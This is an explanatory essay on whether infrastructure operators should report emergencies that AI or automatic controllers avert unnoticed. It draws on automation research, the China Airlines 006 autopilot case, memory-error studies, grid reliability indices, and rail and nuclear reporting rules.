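# Should operators report emergencies that an AI system averted on its own?

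## What a silently averted failure is, and who could be told about it

Power grids, railways, hospitals and computer networks contain automatic systems that correct dangerous conditions before a person has to. A *silently averted failure* is one that such a system prevents without anyone taking part or hearing about it at the time. Accident reporting usually starts when something has gone wrong, but in these cases no harm occurs. The question is whether the company that runs the infrastructure (the *operator*) should still have to tell anyone. This question is older than AI, but operators have now begun to connect AI to equipment as well as using it for forecasts.

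An invented case will serve as the example throughout. On a hot evening, a regional power network supplies a city through two main lines, and one of them is carrying more current than planned. An *AI controller*, an AI system that can act on the infrastructure without waiting for a person's approval, forecasts that the line will exceed its safe limit in nine minutes. If a line stays above its limit, it heats up and sags, and protective equipment disconnects it. Its load would then shift to the second line, which cannot carry the combined load, and the city would lose power. Within a few seconds, the controller opens one switch and closes two others to send part of the power along a longer route. No reading crosses a limit, so no alarm sounds. The control-room staff are busy with a maintenance request elsewhere in the region and notice nothing.

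Grids corrected themselves long before AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the US national laboratory NLR, points out that many parts of a grid already divert power around a problem, or trigger a protection device when current surges, with no immediate human involvement. The classic device is the protective relay, which measures current and disconnects a line when the reading passes a limit that an engineer has set. Anyone who knows the limit can work out what the relay will do. The relay acts only after the limit is passed, and its action is usually easy to notice because the control room's screens show the dead line. An AI controller can act earlier, and its actions are harder to see and predict. The one in the example works from a forecast and a model trained on data, and it acts before any reading is abnormal, while every line stays in service.

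### Terms

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, whoever or whatever prevented it. If an engineer had rerouted the power by hand, the overload would still have been a near miss, though not a silent one. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that some definitions of an AI incident cover only harm that happened, while others also include near misses.

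A *precursor* is an event that would be one step in a possible accident sequence. In the example, the precursor is the first overload, which could lead to the disconnection, then the overload of the second line, then the blackout. A precursor can be as minor as a temperature sensor that reads three degrees low, if the controller relies on it.

A *demand* is an occasion on which a safety system has to act, and the system's *miss rate* is the share of demands on which it fails to prevent the harm. The expected number of failures is the number of demands multiplied by the miss rate. If the controller meets 40 such overloads a year and fails on one in 200, the city should expect a blackout about once every five years. If the network deteriorates and the overloads rise to 200 a year, the city should expect one blackout a year, even though the controller's miss rate hasn't changed.

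*Situational awareness* is knowing what state a system is in and where it is heading. The staff in the example have lost some of it, because they believe the city still has its usual spare capacity when the controller has just used part of it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory review of AI in electricity transmission and distribution, lists this loss among the main operational risks. It warns of models whose decisions staff cannot interpret, and of a reliance on AI that reduces manual checks, so that hidden faults "go unnoticed until critical". Sending the staff a message every time the controller acts is the obvious remedy, but it risks *alarm fatigue*, in which people become less attentive to warnings because most of them need no action.

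### Rescue by the AI and rescue from the AI

In the example, the AI fixed a problem in the network, but an AI could also cause one. Working from a bad forecast, it could order a switching operation that would overload the line, and a simpler program that checks each order against the physics of the network would block it. Again, there would be no blackout and nobody in the control room would know.

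The averted overload and the refused order provide different information, though people often call both "AI near misses". The overload shows that a line is too small for the load it now serves or that the day's plan was wrong, and a grid planner can do something about either. The refused order provides information about the AI, which matters most to the company that built the controller and to every other operator running the same product. Refused orders are also much harder to count. Stewart and colleagues describe hybrid designs of this kind, in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. In such a design, refusals may be routine, and few of the refused orders would have caused a failure.

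Work on AI incidents focuses mostly on failures of the AI. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads to harm. A controller that performed perfectly has not malfunctioned. So even if lawmakers widened such definitions to include near misses, the averted blackout probably would not qualify, and anyone drafting a duty to report it would have to include such cases explicitly.

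Some events belong to both kinds. If the controller's afternoon schedule had loaded the line too heavily, the controller caused the problem it fixed that evening, and a simple count of rescues would still give it credit.

### How far AI already acts alone

The public record on electricity contains little that resembles the controller in the example. Most AI in the sector forecasts or advises. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that utilities were using it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Latitude Media's earlier account of a Californian trial, *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, likewise said that most of the sector's AI tools were for forecasting. ERCOT, the company that runs the Texas grid, describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025)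 as decision support that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. In March, EPRI (2026), a US research institute for the electricity sector, demonstrated an application that sorts alarms, answers plain-English questions about them and, in its latest version, suggests basic actions. The application did not operate any grid equipment in the demonstration.

Systems that would act on their own are mostly still in trials. Sandia, a US national laboratory, tested an AI voltage controller on real power equipment wired to a simulated grid. The test shows how the software behaves with real hardware, but not how it would handle a live network. Researchers at Argonne, another national laboratory, ran their GridMind assistant on standard grid models and intend it to assist control-room staff. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) proposes AI control of grid frequency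 inside a two-stage safety stack. It argues that as solar, wind and battery equipment displaces conventional generators, frequency can change faster than today's automatic control can respond. If that is right, requiring a person to approve each action would not work, because no one could approve it in time.

Some systems in live use are exceptions. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry still approaches fully autonomous optimisation cautiously, but they give working examples in which the system acts on its own output. Their main example is Entergy Louisiana, a utility whose AI reads smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing. They write that the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes by rerouting power and isolating problems automatically. This is the nearest real counterpart to the invented blackout, but the figures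 are second-hand. The description also doesn't distinguish between a prediction that sends a crew out to replace a transformer and a switch that moves with nobody involved, so we can't tell how many of the 536 outages were averted silently. The example does show that somebody can count averted outages, or at least believes they can.

The same review describes wildfire monitoring in California and similar regions, where a model that flags high fire risk near a power line can trigger a shutdown of that line. The shutdown averts one harm by causing a smaller one, and it is hardly silent, since customers lose power.

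Outside electricity, the pattern varies. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres, with staff supervising and able to take back control. In cyber defence, ordinary security software has for decades quarantined suspicious files without asking anyone. The newer AI tools that Stewart and colleagues describe for grid control systems detect an attack in near real time and then write an explanation for a person to read, so they act as advisers. For water, evidence may come from New York, where regulators opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported that the regulators cited a "growing dependency" on the technology. The uses known so far are routine; King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring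 utilities' use of AI*, lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

### Who would hear of it, and in what form

The control-room staff could use news of the averted blackout soonest. They could postpone maintenance on the second line or call up a power station nearer the city that same evening, but a report that arrived the next month would be useless to them.

A regulator can be told later, since it wants to know whether the overloads are growing more frequent and whether the operator is relying on the controller instead of building a bigger line. Other operators that run the same controller or type of line would also want to know, as would the public, which pays for the network and would suffer the blackout if the controller failed. These other operators and the public would receive the same published text, so they count here as one audience, though the operators can do far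 more with the technical detail.

A duty to tell them could take four forms. The lightest is to *keep a log*, which nobody reads until an inspector or investigator asks for it. Even this would be a change for many companies. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. A useful log has to record context as well as switchings. Sidhu and colleagues would include technical context, such as the actions an AI agent took and any change in its permissions, and organisational context, such as who approved a modification and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. The other three forms depend on the log, because an operator cannot report an event it cannot reconstruct.

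An *aggregate report* gives counts and rates at regular intervals and doesn't describe single events. The operator might state that in the past quarter the controller rerouted power 61 times to prevent an overload, four of them with less than ten minutes to spare. An *event notification* covers one event and is due within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours. *Publication* makes either kind of report available to anyone. These forms can be combined. A sensible rule might require a log of every event, a quarterly count to the regulator, and a notification only when the margin was very small.

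New York now requires utilities to file something similar to an aggregate report, but without counts of averted failures. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), the state's Public Service Commission wants each utility to explain twice a year how it uses AI and whether the models are classical machine learning or generative, with the first filing due within 60 days. A New York utility with the controller from the example would disclose that it reroutes power with AI, but nothing in the requirement as reported would oblige it to mention the failure averted on the hot evening.

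Any reporting rule has to define what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the controller reroutes power five times before midnight because of the same weak line, an operator could defensibly report one near-blackout or five.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. It grew out of a closed session of 36 experts from government, industry, civil society and universities in London in December 2025. The participants saw danger both in reporting duties that overlook near misses and early warnings and in duties that create excessive noise. The recommendation is one compromise between these dangers, though the document does not present it as a consensus. Under this scheme, the operator could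 choose whether to report the averted blackout to the regulator.

### The case for a duty and the case against

Those who favour a duty to report can argue that only the operator knows how often its system averts a failure. Outsiders can't tell whether a city without blackouts had a controller that averted two last year or two hundred, though the second city is in far more danger. When ordinary failures occur, the people affected report some of those that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But the public can't report a blackout that didn't happen. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically for this reason, and AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Without one, the regulator first learns how much the city depended on the controller when it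 fails, and by then the staff have had no recent practice in doing its job. The controller already produces the data, so the extra cost of passing on a count should be small, and other operators with the same weak line could fix theirs before it causes an emergency.

Opponents of a reporting duty can reply that the system did what the operator bought it to do. A grid adjusts itself all day, and there is no clear line between a rescue and routine control. Relays and automatic switches have worked for decades without operators notifying the regulator each time. The claim that a blackout would have happened is also a forecast, usually from the same model whose performance is in question. An operator that sets its controller to act early and often will have more to report than a careless one that runs close to the limit, or one with no controller, so the duty could penalise caution and discourage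 a technology that prevents blackouts. The Future Society observes that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret such disclosures and the legal authority to act on them. Writing reports that go unread takes engineers' time away from work on the weak line. If the reports were published in any detail, they would also show where the network is easiest to break.

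## How automatic recovery hides trouble

Opponents of a reporting duty are right that the controller did its job on the hot evening. One such evening may mean very little, but the danger builds up over many. If the underlying fault grows, the controller corrects a little more each time, which holds steady the readings that staff would otherwise have used to notice the fault.

Suppose that the evening load on the weak line exceeds the line's safe limit by three more megawatts each month, and that the controller can divert at most 60 megawatts along the longer route. It diverts three megawatts in the first month, 30 in the tenth and 60 in the twentieth, when it reaches its maximum. Throughout this time the line runs at its limit, and the screens in the control room look the same. In the next month the staff see an overload of three megawatts, which they could easily take for a small problem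 that began that day. The real excess is 63 megawatts, and it has been growing for nearly two years. If they suspect the controller and switch it off, the overload on the line immediately rises to 63 megawatts.

If D is the size of the disturbance and C is the largest correction the controller can make, the visible error is zero when D is at most C, and D − C when D is larger. The error can therefore be zero both in a healthy network and in one where D will exceed C on the next hot day. Only the size of the correction distinguishes them. The controller computes it constantly, but the staff may never see it.

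Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same effect in industrial plants. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes it causes, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Engineers at the time listed gradual decline under strain as one advantage people have over machines. Bainbridge thought computers should not be designed to decline this way, because it makes failures harder to spot, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

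Her paper also explains why the people who take over are badly placed to do so. Manual skill fades without use. Staff who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. People can't solve the problem by watching more carefully, because even a motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. One of her ironies is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. By month 21, the staff in the example may not have relieved that line by hand for almost two years.

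### Two flights that an autopilot held level

Aviation has the best-documented cases. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes one that reached him only because an airline captain chose to report it to NASA's voluntary reporting system. At 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that he was feeding all three engines from one tank while the level in a different tank was falling. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel streaming from the wing had left the plane about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating by turning the wheel. Neither pilot had noticed the wheel until the falling fuel level prompted them to look around.

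On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot ran out of room. The US accident investigator describes the flight in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later, the engine went out. Losing thrust on one side makes an aircraft turn and roll towards that side. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll. It turned the control wheel further and further to the left, until it reached the limit of its authority at 22.9 degrees. The flight recorder stored the wheel's position and the bank of the wings:

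| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds of the table, the wheel moved by 16 degrees and the wings by about one degree. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and did not regularly scan the wheel. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the autopilot had been at its limit for 67 seconds, and the aircraft he took over was almost on its side. He lost his orientation, and the plane fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured.

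Norman writes that the crew did not have enough time to work out the cause. The NTSB is harder on the crew, who knew that the engine had a problem and had more than three minutes. The training manual also covered what the captain should do with the rudder and the autopilot, but he didn't know how much correction the aircraft already needed. The investigators concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Even so, they gave the captain's preoccupation and poor monitoring as the probable cause and made no recommendations. Norman and the NTSB can both be right, because a more attentive captain would have looked at his instruments, and a cockpit that displayed the growing correction prominently would have depended less on his attention.

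The same engine had lost thrust on flights on 15 and 18 February. Each time, the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and logged the problem, and mechanics checked the engine, replacing several parts after the second flight. The airline had therefore recorded and acted on two precursors in the week of the accident, but the engine failed again. Reporting a fault gives someone a chance to fix it, but doesn't guarantee that the repair will work.

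### Feedback to the people in charge

Norman blamed too little feedback from the automation, not too much automation. He compared a captain who hands the aircraft to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it, and the crew would start looking for the reason long before the wheel reached its limit. Norman therefore wanted automatic systems to provide continuous, unobtrusive information about what they were doing, including how hard they were working. He gave conventional alarms, each with its own fixed threshold, as an example of what to avoid.

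Norman pointed out that a human colleague can be silent too. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. He rarely answered his first officer's callouts, so his silence probably raised no suspicion. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated while flying an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

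It is less clear how well feedback works once it is built. While writing his paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the turned wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found a similar pattern in a series of simulator studies and incident reports. Crews generally discovered that they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected, rather than from the displays of the automation's state. The information was available, but people had to work too hard to interpret it. Bainbridge mentions an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because people made the decisions themselves anyway and then also had to check the computer.

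These findings are good evidence that weak feedback fails but not much evidence that better feedback works, because none of them compares a crew that receives the running commentary Norman had in mind with a crew that doesn't. He planned a formal experiment of that kind in 1989.

Woods and Sarter specified that such a display should indicate when the automation is having trouble, taking extreme action or approaching the end of its range. They recommended feedback that escalates in stages, because a sound every time the automation acts would be too much and an alarm at a single threshold usually comes too early or too late. For the invented controller, the simplest version would be a bar showing how much of the 60 megawatts is in use, which would read 5% in the first month and 50% in the tenth. Norman conceded that any competent programmer could build a monitor for one known quantity like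 this. The difficulty is that the next fault will involve some other quantity that nobody chose to display.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods returned to the problem in 2024, describing some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong" (quoted in Barshi, 2024, *In, On, and Out of the Loop*). Barshi, a NASA researcher, takes their work as a call for designers to ensure that powerful systems are at least not silent, since nobody can rule out that they will sometimes be wrong. The autopilot in the fuel leak was strong, silent and right, and so is the controller on the hot evening. But the controller could go from right to wrong without anything changing on the staff's screens. In a talk last December, Woods (2025) extended the concern to AI agents. He argued that the consequences of misbehaviour grow as people delegate more authority to software, and he revived Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about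 machines that cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in.

Even excellent feedback mainly helps the people on shift. A team that sees the bar at 50% one evening can postpone maintenance, but it may not know that the bar was at 20% in the spring. Operators can see the trend only if somebody records the corrections and counts them.

### What corrected errors predict

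The largest body of data on whether such counts are useful comes from computer memory. Servers store extra check bits with their data. When a few bits flip, circuits use the check bits to restore the correct value, and the software keeps running normally. If too many bits are wrong at once, the error is uncorrectable and the machine typically has to shut down. A corrected error is thus a small averted failure that would otherwise go unnoticed, but many data centres log it.

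*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), by Bianca Schroeder and colleagues, was the first large study of these logs and covers most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. About a third of the machines corrected at least one memory error a year, while 1.3% had one that could not be corrected. Among the memory modules that had any errors, the worst fifth produced over 94% of the corrected ones. A typical affected module had between 42 and 167 a year, depending on the type of server, but the averages ranged from 20,000 to 140,000. The researchers took this concentration as a sign of permanent defects, because random disturbances such as cosmic rays would not keep hitting the same modules.

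Several later studies, cited in *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field* (2024), found that uncorrected errors were more likely in memory modules with earlier corrected ones. In *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often corrected errors came first, using 2023 logs from about 250,000 servers in Huawei's cloud. Of the modules that had an uncorrectable error, 73% had corrected errors first on an older Intel platform and 82% on Huawei's own. On a newer Intel platform only 42% did, so most failed without this warning.

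Most corrected errors lead to nothing worse. On the older Intel platform, more than 50,000 modules had corrected errors and more than 2,000 had uncorrectable ones, so only about 3% of the modules with corrected errors went on to fail during the ten months of data. Replacing every module after its first corrected error would be very wasteful. Yu and colleagues therefore trained models on the pattern of the errors, including whether they spread across rows and banks of a chip. On the same platform, their best model caught 80% of the failures that followed corrected errors, and 54% of its alarms were correct. The test left out modules that failed suddenly. Since corrected errors preceded about 73% of uncorrectable failures, the model would catch roughly 58% of the total (0.80 × 0.73).

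The researchers estimated that acting on the alarms would still reduce interruptions to customers' virtual machines by 65% in the cases they tested. They assumed that moving customers off a suspect server interrupts a tenth of them. If the interrupted share were larger than the share of alarms that are correct, acting on the alarms would cause more interruptions than it prevented.

The relation found in memory chips may not hold for power networks, and it doesn't hold even for all computer hardware. In a six-year study of flash drives in Google's data centres, the rate of raw bit errors did not predict uncorrectable errors. Each industry would have to keep and study its own records to learn whether averted emergencies predict failures, for example whether averted overloads predict blackouts.

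The Google data also suggests that ranking operators by their number of rescues could be misleading. On one type of server, which the study calls platform A, around 20% of memory modules had corrected errors each year. On platforms C and D only about 3% did, yet a module there was three to six times as likely to have an uncorrectable error as one on platform A. According to the study, this is probably because platform A used a stronger error-correcting code. So although a rising count within one system can be a bad sign, a higher count than another system's may just reflect better protection.

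Newer memory hides more of this history. *RangeGuard* (2026) explains that recent generations correct many errors inside the chip, before anything outside can register them. Uncorrectable errors in this kind of memory can still interrupt work. Meta attributed 72 unexpected interruptions to them over 54 days of training a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics chips. Unless the chip reports how many errors it corrects internally, a program like Huawei's has fewer warnings to learn from.

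### Outages that drop out of the statistics

Official figures can also leave out short outages that end when a power line repairs itself. Many utilities measure reliability according to IEEE 1366, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE. Its two best-known indices are SAIFI, the average number of interruptions per customer per year, and SAIDI, the average number of minutes each customer spends without power per year. Both include only *sustained* interruptions, which last more than five minutes. Shorter ones go into a separate index, MAIFI, so a regulator that looks only at SAIFI and SAIDI won't see them.

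On a *self-healing* line, automatic switches locate a fault, isolate the damaged section and supply the healthy sections from a neighbouring line, often within a minute or so. Take an invented utility with 100,000 customers and 50 faults a year, most of them caused by trees. Each fault hits a line with 2,000 customers and takes 90 minutes to repair. Without automation, all 2,000 wait for the crew. With it, 1,500 get their power back within a minute and only the 500 on the damaged section have to wait. The utility then neglects its tree trimming, and the faults double:

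| | 50 faults, no automation | 50 faults, self-healing | 100 faults, self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIFI (sustained interruptions per customer) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SAIDI (minutes per customer) | 90 | 22.5 | 45 |
| MAIFI (momentary interruptions per customer) | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Twice as many trees are hitting the lines, yet both headline figures are still half of what they were before automation. The figures correctly show that customers spend half as long without power, and a regulator would be wrong only to treat them as a measure of the network's condition. A regulator that compared the second and third columns would notice the deterioration, but if the utility installs its switches gradually while the trees grow, there may never be two years with the same level of automation to compare.

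MAIFI would help here because it doubles along with the faults, but it would miss the averted blackout, in which no customer lost power even for a second. The outages that Entergy Louisiana's system reportedly prevented also appear in none of the three indices, to the extent that the system acted before any customer lost power.

### What an accident-free record can show

A better controller than the one assumed earlier might still receive 40 demands a year but miss only one in 1,000. The expected number of blackouts would then be 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 a year, or an average of one every 25 years. If blackouts occur independently at a constant rate r, the probability of having none in t years is e^(−rt). Over five years at 0.04 a year, that probability is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

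If the network deteriorates until there are 120 demands a year, the expected rate of blackouts triples to 0.12 a year, but the probability of five years without one is still 0.55. A regulator who sees five clean years therefore learns very little about whether the network has deteriorated, because a healthy network is only one and a half times as likely to produce that record. A count of demands would show the deterioration within a year. If the true average is 40, the count in most years will fall between about 28 and 52, so 120 would be far outside that range. A quarterly count would also be enough, because 30 demands in three months instead of the expected ten would happen by chance less than once in a million times.

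Suppose the miss rate then rises to one in 50, perhaps because the extra load leaves the controller fewer spare routes. At 120 demands a year, the city should expect 2.4 blackouts, or one every five months. The problem will show up in the accident record only once the blackouts have begun.

Five years without an accident also puts an upper limit on the accident rate. At 0.6 accidents a year, the chance of a clean five-year record would be e^(−3), or about 5%, so a clean record rules out rates above roughly 0.6 a year at 95% confidence. The true rate could still be one blackout every two years. If the operator has also counted 200 demands over those five years without a miss, it can put the miss rate below about one in 67. To demonstrate a miss rate below one in 1,000 this way, it would need around 3,000 demands without a miss, which would take 75 years at 40 a year.

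These calculations assume that demands are independent and that the miss rate stays constant. Real demands come in clusters, because a heatwave strains the same line on several evenings in a row. Suppose the 40 demands a year come from eight heatwaves with five demands each, and the controller either handles a whole heatwave or fails throughout it. The expected number of failures is still 0.04 a year, but failures now come five at a time, so the chance of a clean five-year record rises from 82% to 96%. A clean record is therefore even weaker evidence of safety. Clustering also makes the count of demands noisier, though a jump from 40 to 120 would still stand out.

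A constant miss rate is the more doubtful assumption. A software update can suddenly change the rate for every operator that runs the same controller. The rate may also rise with the demands, because a network that needs more rescues has less spare capacity to carry them out. In that case the formula still holds for any given year, but multiplying this year's demands by last year's miss rate gives a figure that is too low. Nobody will know the new rate until the controller has missed a few times, though data on how close each event came to failure could give earlier warning.

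The count depends on how early the controller acts. If the operator changes a setting so that the controller responds to overloads forecast 20 minutes ahead instead of ten, the number of demands could triple even though the network has not changed. A rail rule already requires counts of this kind from automatic safety systems. An operator that reported such a count for a power network would also have to report the setting and every change to it, or the regulator could mistake a change in the setting for a failing line.

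## Duties triggered when a safety system acts: nuclear power, rail, electricity and aviation

Every reporting rule has a *trigger*, the condition that makes an event reportable. In most accident law the trigger is harm, but in a few industries it is the activation of a safety system, so operators must report even when the system worked as intended. US railroads file regular counts of such activations, and US nuclear plants have reported individual activations for more than forty years.

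### How often the brakes stepped in

*Positive train control* (PTC) stops a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead, and continually calculates the distance the train would need to stop. If the margin gets too small, the computer warns the driver. If the driver doesn't slow down, it applies the brakes, which railroads call an *enforcement*. The driver would notice an enforcement, but without a reporting duty the railroad wouldn't have to tell anyone outside the company.

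Under 49 U.S.C. 20157(m), reproduced in the Federal Railroad Administration's form *Quarterly Report of PTC System Performance*, the railroad that controls a stretch of track must report each quarter how many PTC enforcements occurred there and the number "in which it is reasonable to assume an accident or incident was prevented". Other railroads using the track pass their figures to it continuously, and the report is due about a month after the quarter ends.

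Most of the other counts concern problems with PTC itself. The railroad reports how often the system failed to start, how often it cut out during a journey and how often it malfunctioned. For each, it states whether the cause lay on the locomotive, beside the track, in communications, in the back office or outside PTC. It also gives the number of scheduled start-ups and the train miles that PTC covered, so that FRA can calculate rates. In the invented figures on FRA's sample sheet, one track segment has two enforcements in 800,100 train miles (2.5 per million) and another has three in 440,004 (6.8 per million), although with so few events the difference could easily be chance.

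The form does not explain when it is "reasonable to assume" that PTC prevented an accident. Suppose PTC brakes a train that would have rolled a few metres past a red signal with nothing on the track beyond. This is an enforcement, but two railroads could disagree in good faith about whether it prevented an accident. PTC also has to allow for heavy trains and poor braking, so it will sometimes stop a driver who would have stopped in time anyway. The total number of enforcements therefore overstates the number of prevented accidents, and the reported number of prevented accidents depends on who fills in the form. The codes are also inconsistent, since one sheet gives prevented accidents their own code while a column heading on another puts them under the code for enforcements. The form also has no field for a change in the braking software, which could raise or lower the count with no change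 in how people drive.

Congress introduced quarterly reports in November 2021. It told FRA to make them less frequent after three years, but still at least twice a year, unless the agency published a justification for keeping them quarterly. FRA did so in the Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024). After six quarters of reports, it wrote that it could follow reliability trends without waiting half a year for new data. It used the data to plan inspections and audits, and to concentrate on track segments where PTC failures were frequent or increasing. Quarterly reports also let it intervene sooner and check that railroads kept correcting their faults.

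Nearly all of these are reasons to count PTC's failures. FRA says it uses the number of prevented accidents to evaluate how much PTC improves safety and whether it meets its objectives. On the invented power network, a regulator would instead want the count as a warning that the lines are deteriorating. The rail law does little to encourage using the count as a warning. Railroads must summarise what they are doing to reduce start-up failures, cut-outs and malfunctions, but they do not have to explain a doubling in enforcements. If enforcements rose because drivers had begun to rely on the system to brake for them, the railroad would have to report the higher number, but it would be up to FRA to ask why.

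In 2025 FRA repealed an older regulation that required the same report twice a year, because the quarterly report, which is still required, had made it redundant. The government's approval of the form runs until 31 March 2027, and FRA must invite public comment before renewing it.

What the public learns from these reports is less clear. The reporting law does not require FRA to publish the counts, and a railroad can request confidentiality for all or part of its form. The 2024 notice includes a defence of collecting the data but no national total of prevented accidents. The official estimate of the work is modest, at 24 hours per report, or 96 hours a year for each railroad that files. This supports the argument that an operator of an AI system could report a count with little work, though railroads have an easier task because a brake application is easy to recognise.

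### Notices about reactors that shut down safely

A nuclear plant's *reactor protection system* monitors measurements such as pressure and power. When one passes a set limit, the system inserts the control rods, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a *scram* or trip. Other safety systems can then inject cooling water, seal the containment building or start emergency diesel generators.

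Under 10 CFR 50.72, a nuclear plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within four hours if its protection system shuts down a running reactor, even if nothing went wrong afterwards. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives the rule's text as of July 2026. The table lists the main triggers and the effect that a 2024 draft rule by NRC staff would have had on each.

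| Event | Deadline | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plant declares an emergency | 1 hour | Keep |
| Plant departs from its technical specifications in an emergency | 1 hour | Keep |
| Plant begins a shutdown that its technical specifications require | 4 hours | Keep |
| Protection system shuts down a running reactor | 4 hours | Keep |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor's cooling system, or should have | 4 hours | Drop |
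| Plant plans a news release, or notifies another agency, about a health, safety or environmental matter | 4 hours | Drop |
| Another listed safety system activates in response to a valid signal | 8 hours | Drop |
| Plant is seriously degraded, or in an unanalysed condition that significantly reduces safety | 8 hours | Keep |
| A condition could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours | Drop |
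| Plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency or communicate about it | 8 hours | Drop |
| Contaminated person goes to an outside medical facility | 8 hours | Drop |

A *valid* signal responds to real conditions in the plant, rather than to a faulty sensor or a technician's mistake. The eight-hour trigger for safety systems covers only valid activations, while the four-hour trigger for shutting down a running reactor also covers shutdowns caused by false alarms. Neither covers an activation that was part of a planned sequence during testing or operation. The plant also doesn't have to report the failure of a single component as a threat to a safety function if a working duplicate in the same system could have performed that function.

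Because the emergency cooling rule includes the words "or should have", it covers both activations of the safety system and cases in which the system should have activated but didn't. The rule therefore comes close to counting demands on the system. A rule that counted only activations would miss the failures to activate, which are the worst case. Similarly, an operator that logged only its AI controller's actions would have no record of times when the controller should have acted but didn't.

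A second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written report within 60 days for many of the same events, including automatic and manual activations of the listed systems. The plant must describe the event, its causes, its safety consequences and the corrective action, and mention similar earlier events. For most invalid activations, a telephone call within 60 days is enough. NRC publishes the written reports, and analysts use some of them to estimate how close a plant came to damaging its core.

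The telephone notice therefore mainly adds speed. It lets NRC ask questions while the event is going on, and the plant must keep a line open if NRC requests it. During the event, the plant must also immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood".

### The petition to end the immediate notices

The duty dates from February 1980, eleven months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Plants originally had to report 12 types of significant event within an hour, according to NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. NRC argued that its ability to make timely decisions depended heavily on how quickly plants told it what was happening. Amendments in 1983, 1992 and 2000 separated emergencies from lesser events, dropped some categories and introduced the longer deadlines.

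In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned to abolish immediate notices for all non-emergency events. NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) announced that the agency would assess whether the notices were an unnecessary burden. The commissioners told their staff not to shift the plants' work of gathering and passing on information to NRC's resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants. They also told staff to abandon the project if the costs outweighed the benefits or if it "would unacceptably degrade the NRC's situational awareness".

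In June 2024, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft proposal with a paper explaining it, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). They recommended dropping six reporting triggers for non-emergency events and keeping five. The proposal would have kept the call required after an automatic shutdown of a running reactor, but dropped the notices for emergency cooling and other valid activations. The staff reasoned that the events it would drop were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action from NRC, or would come to its attention in other ways.

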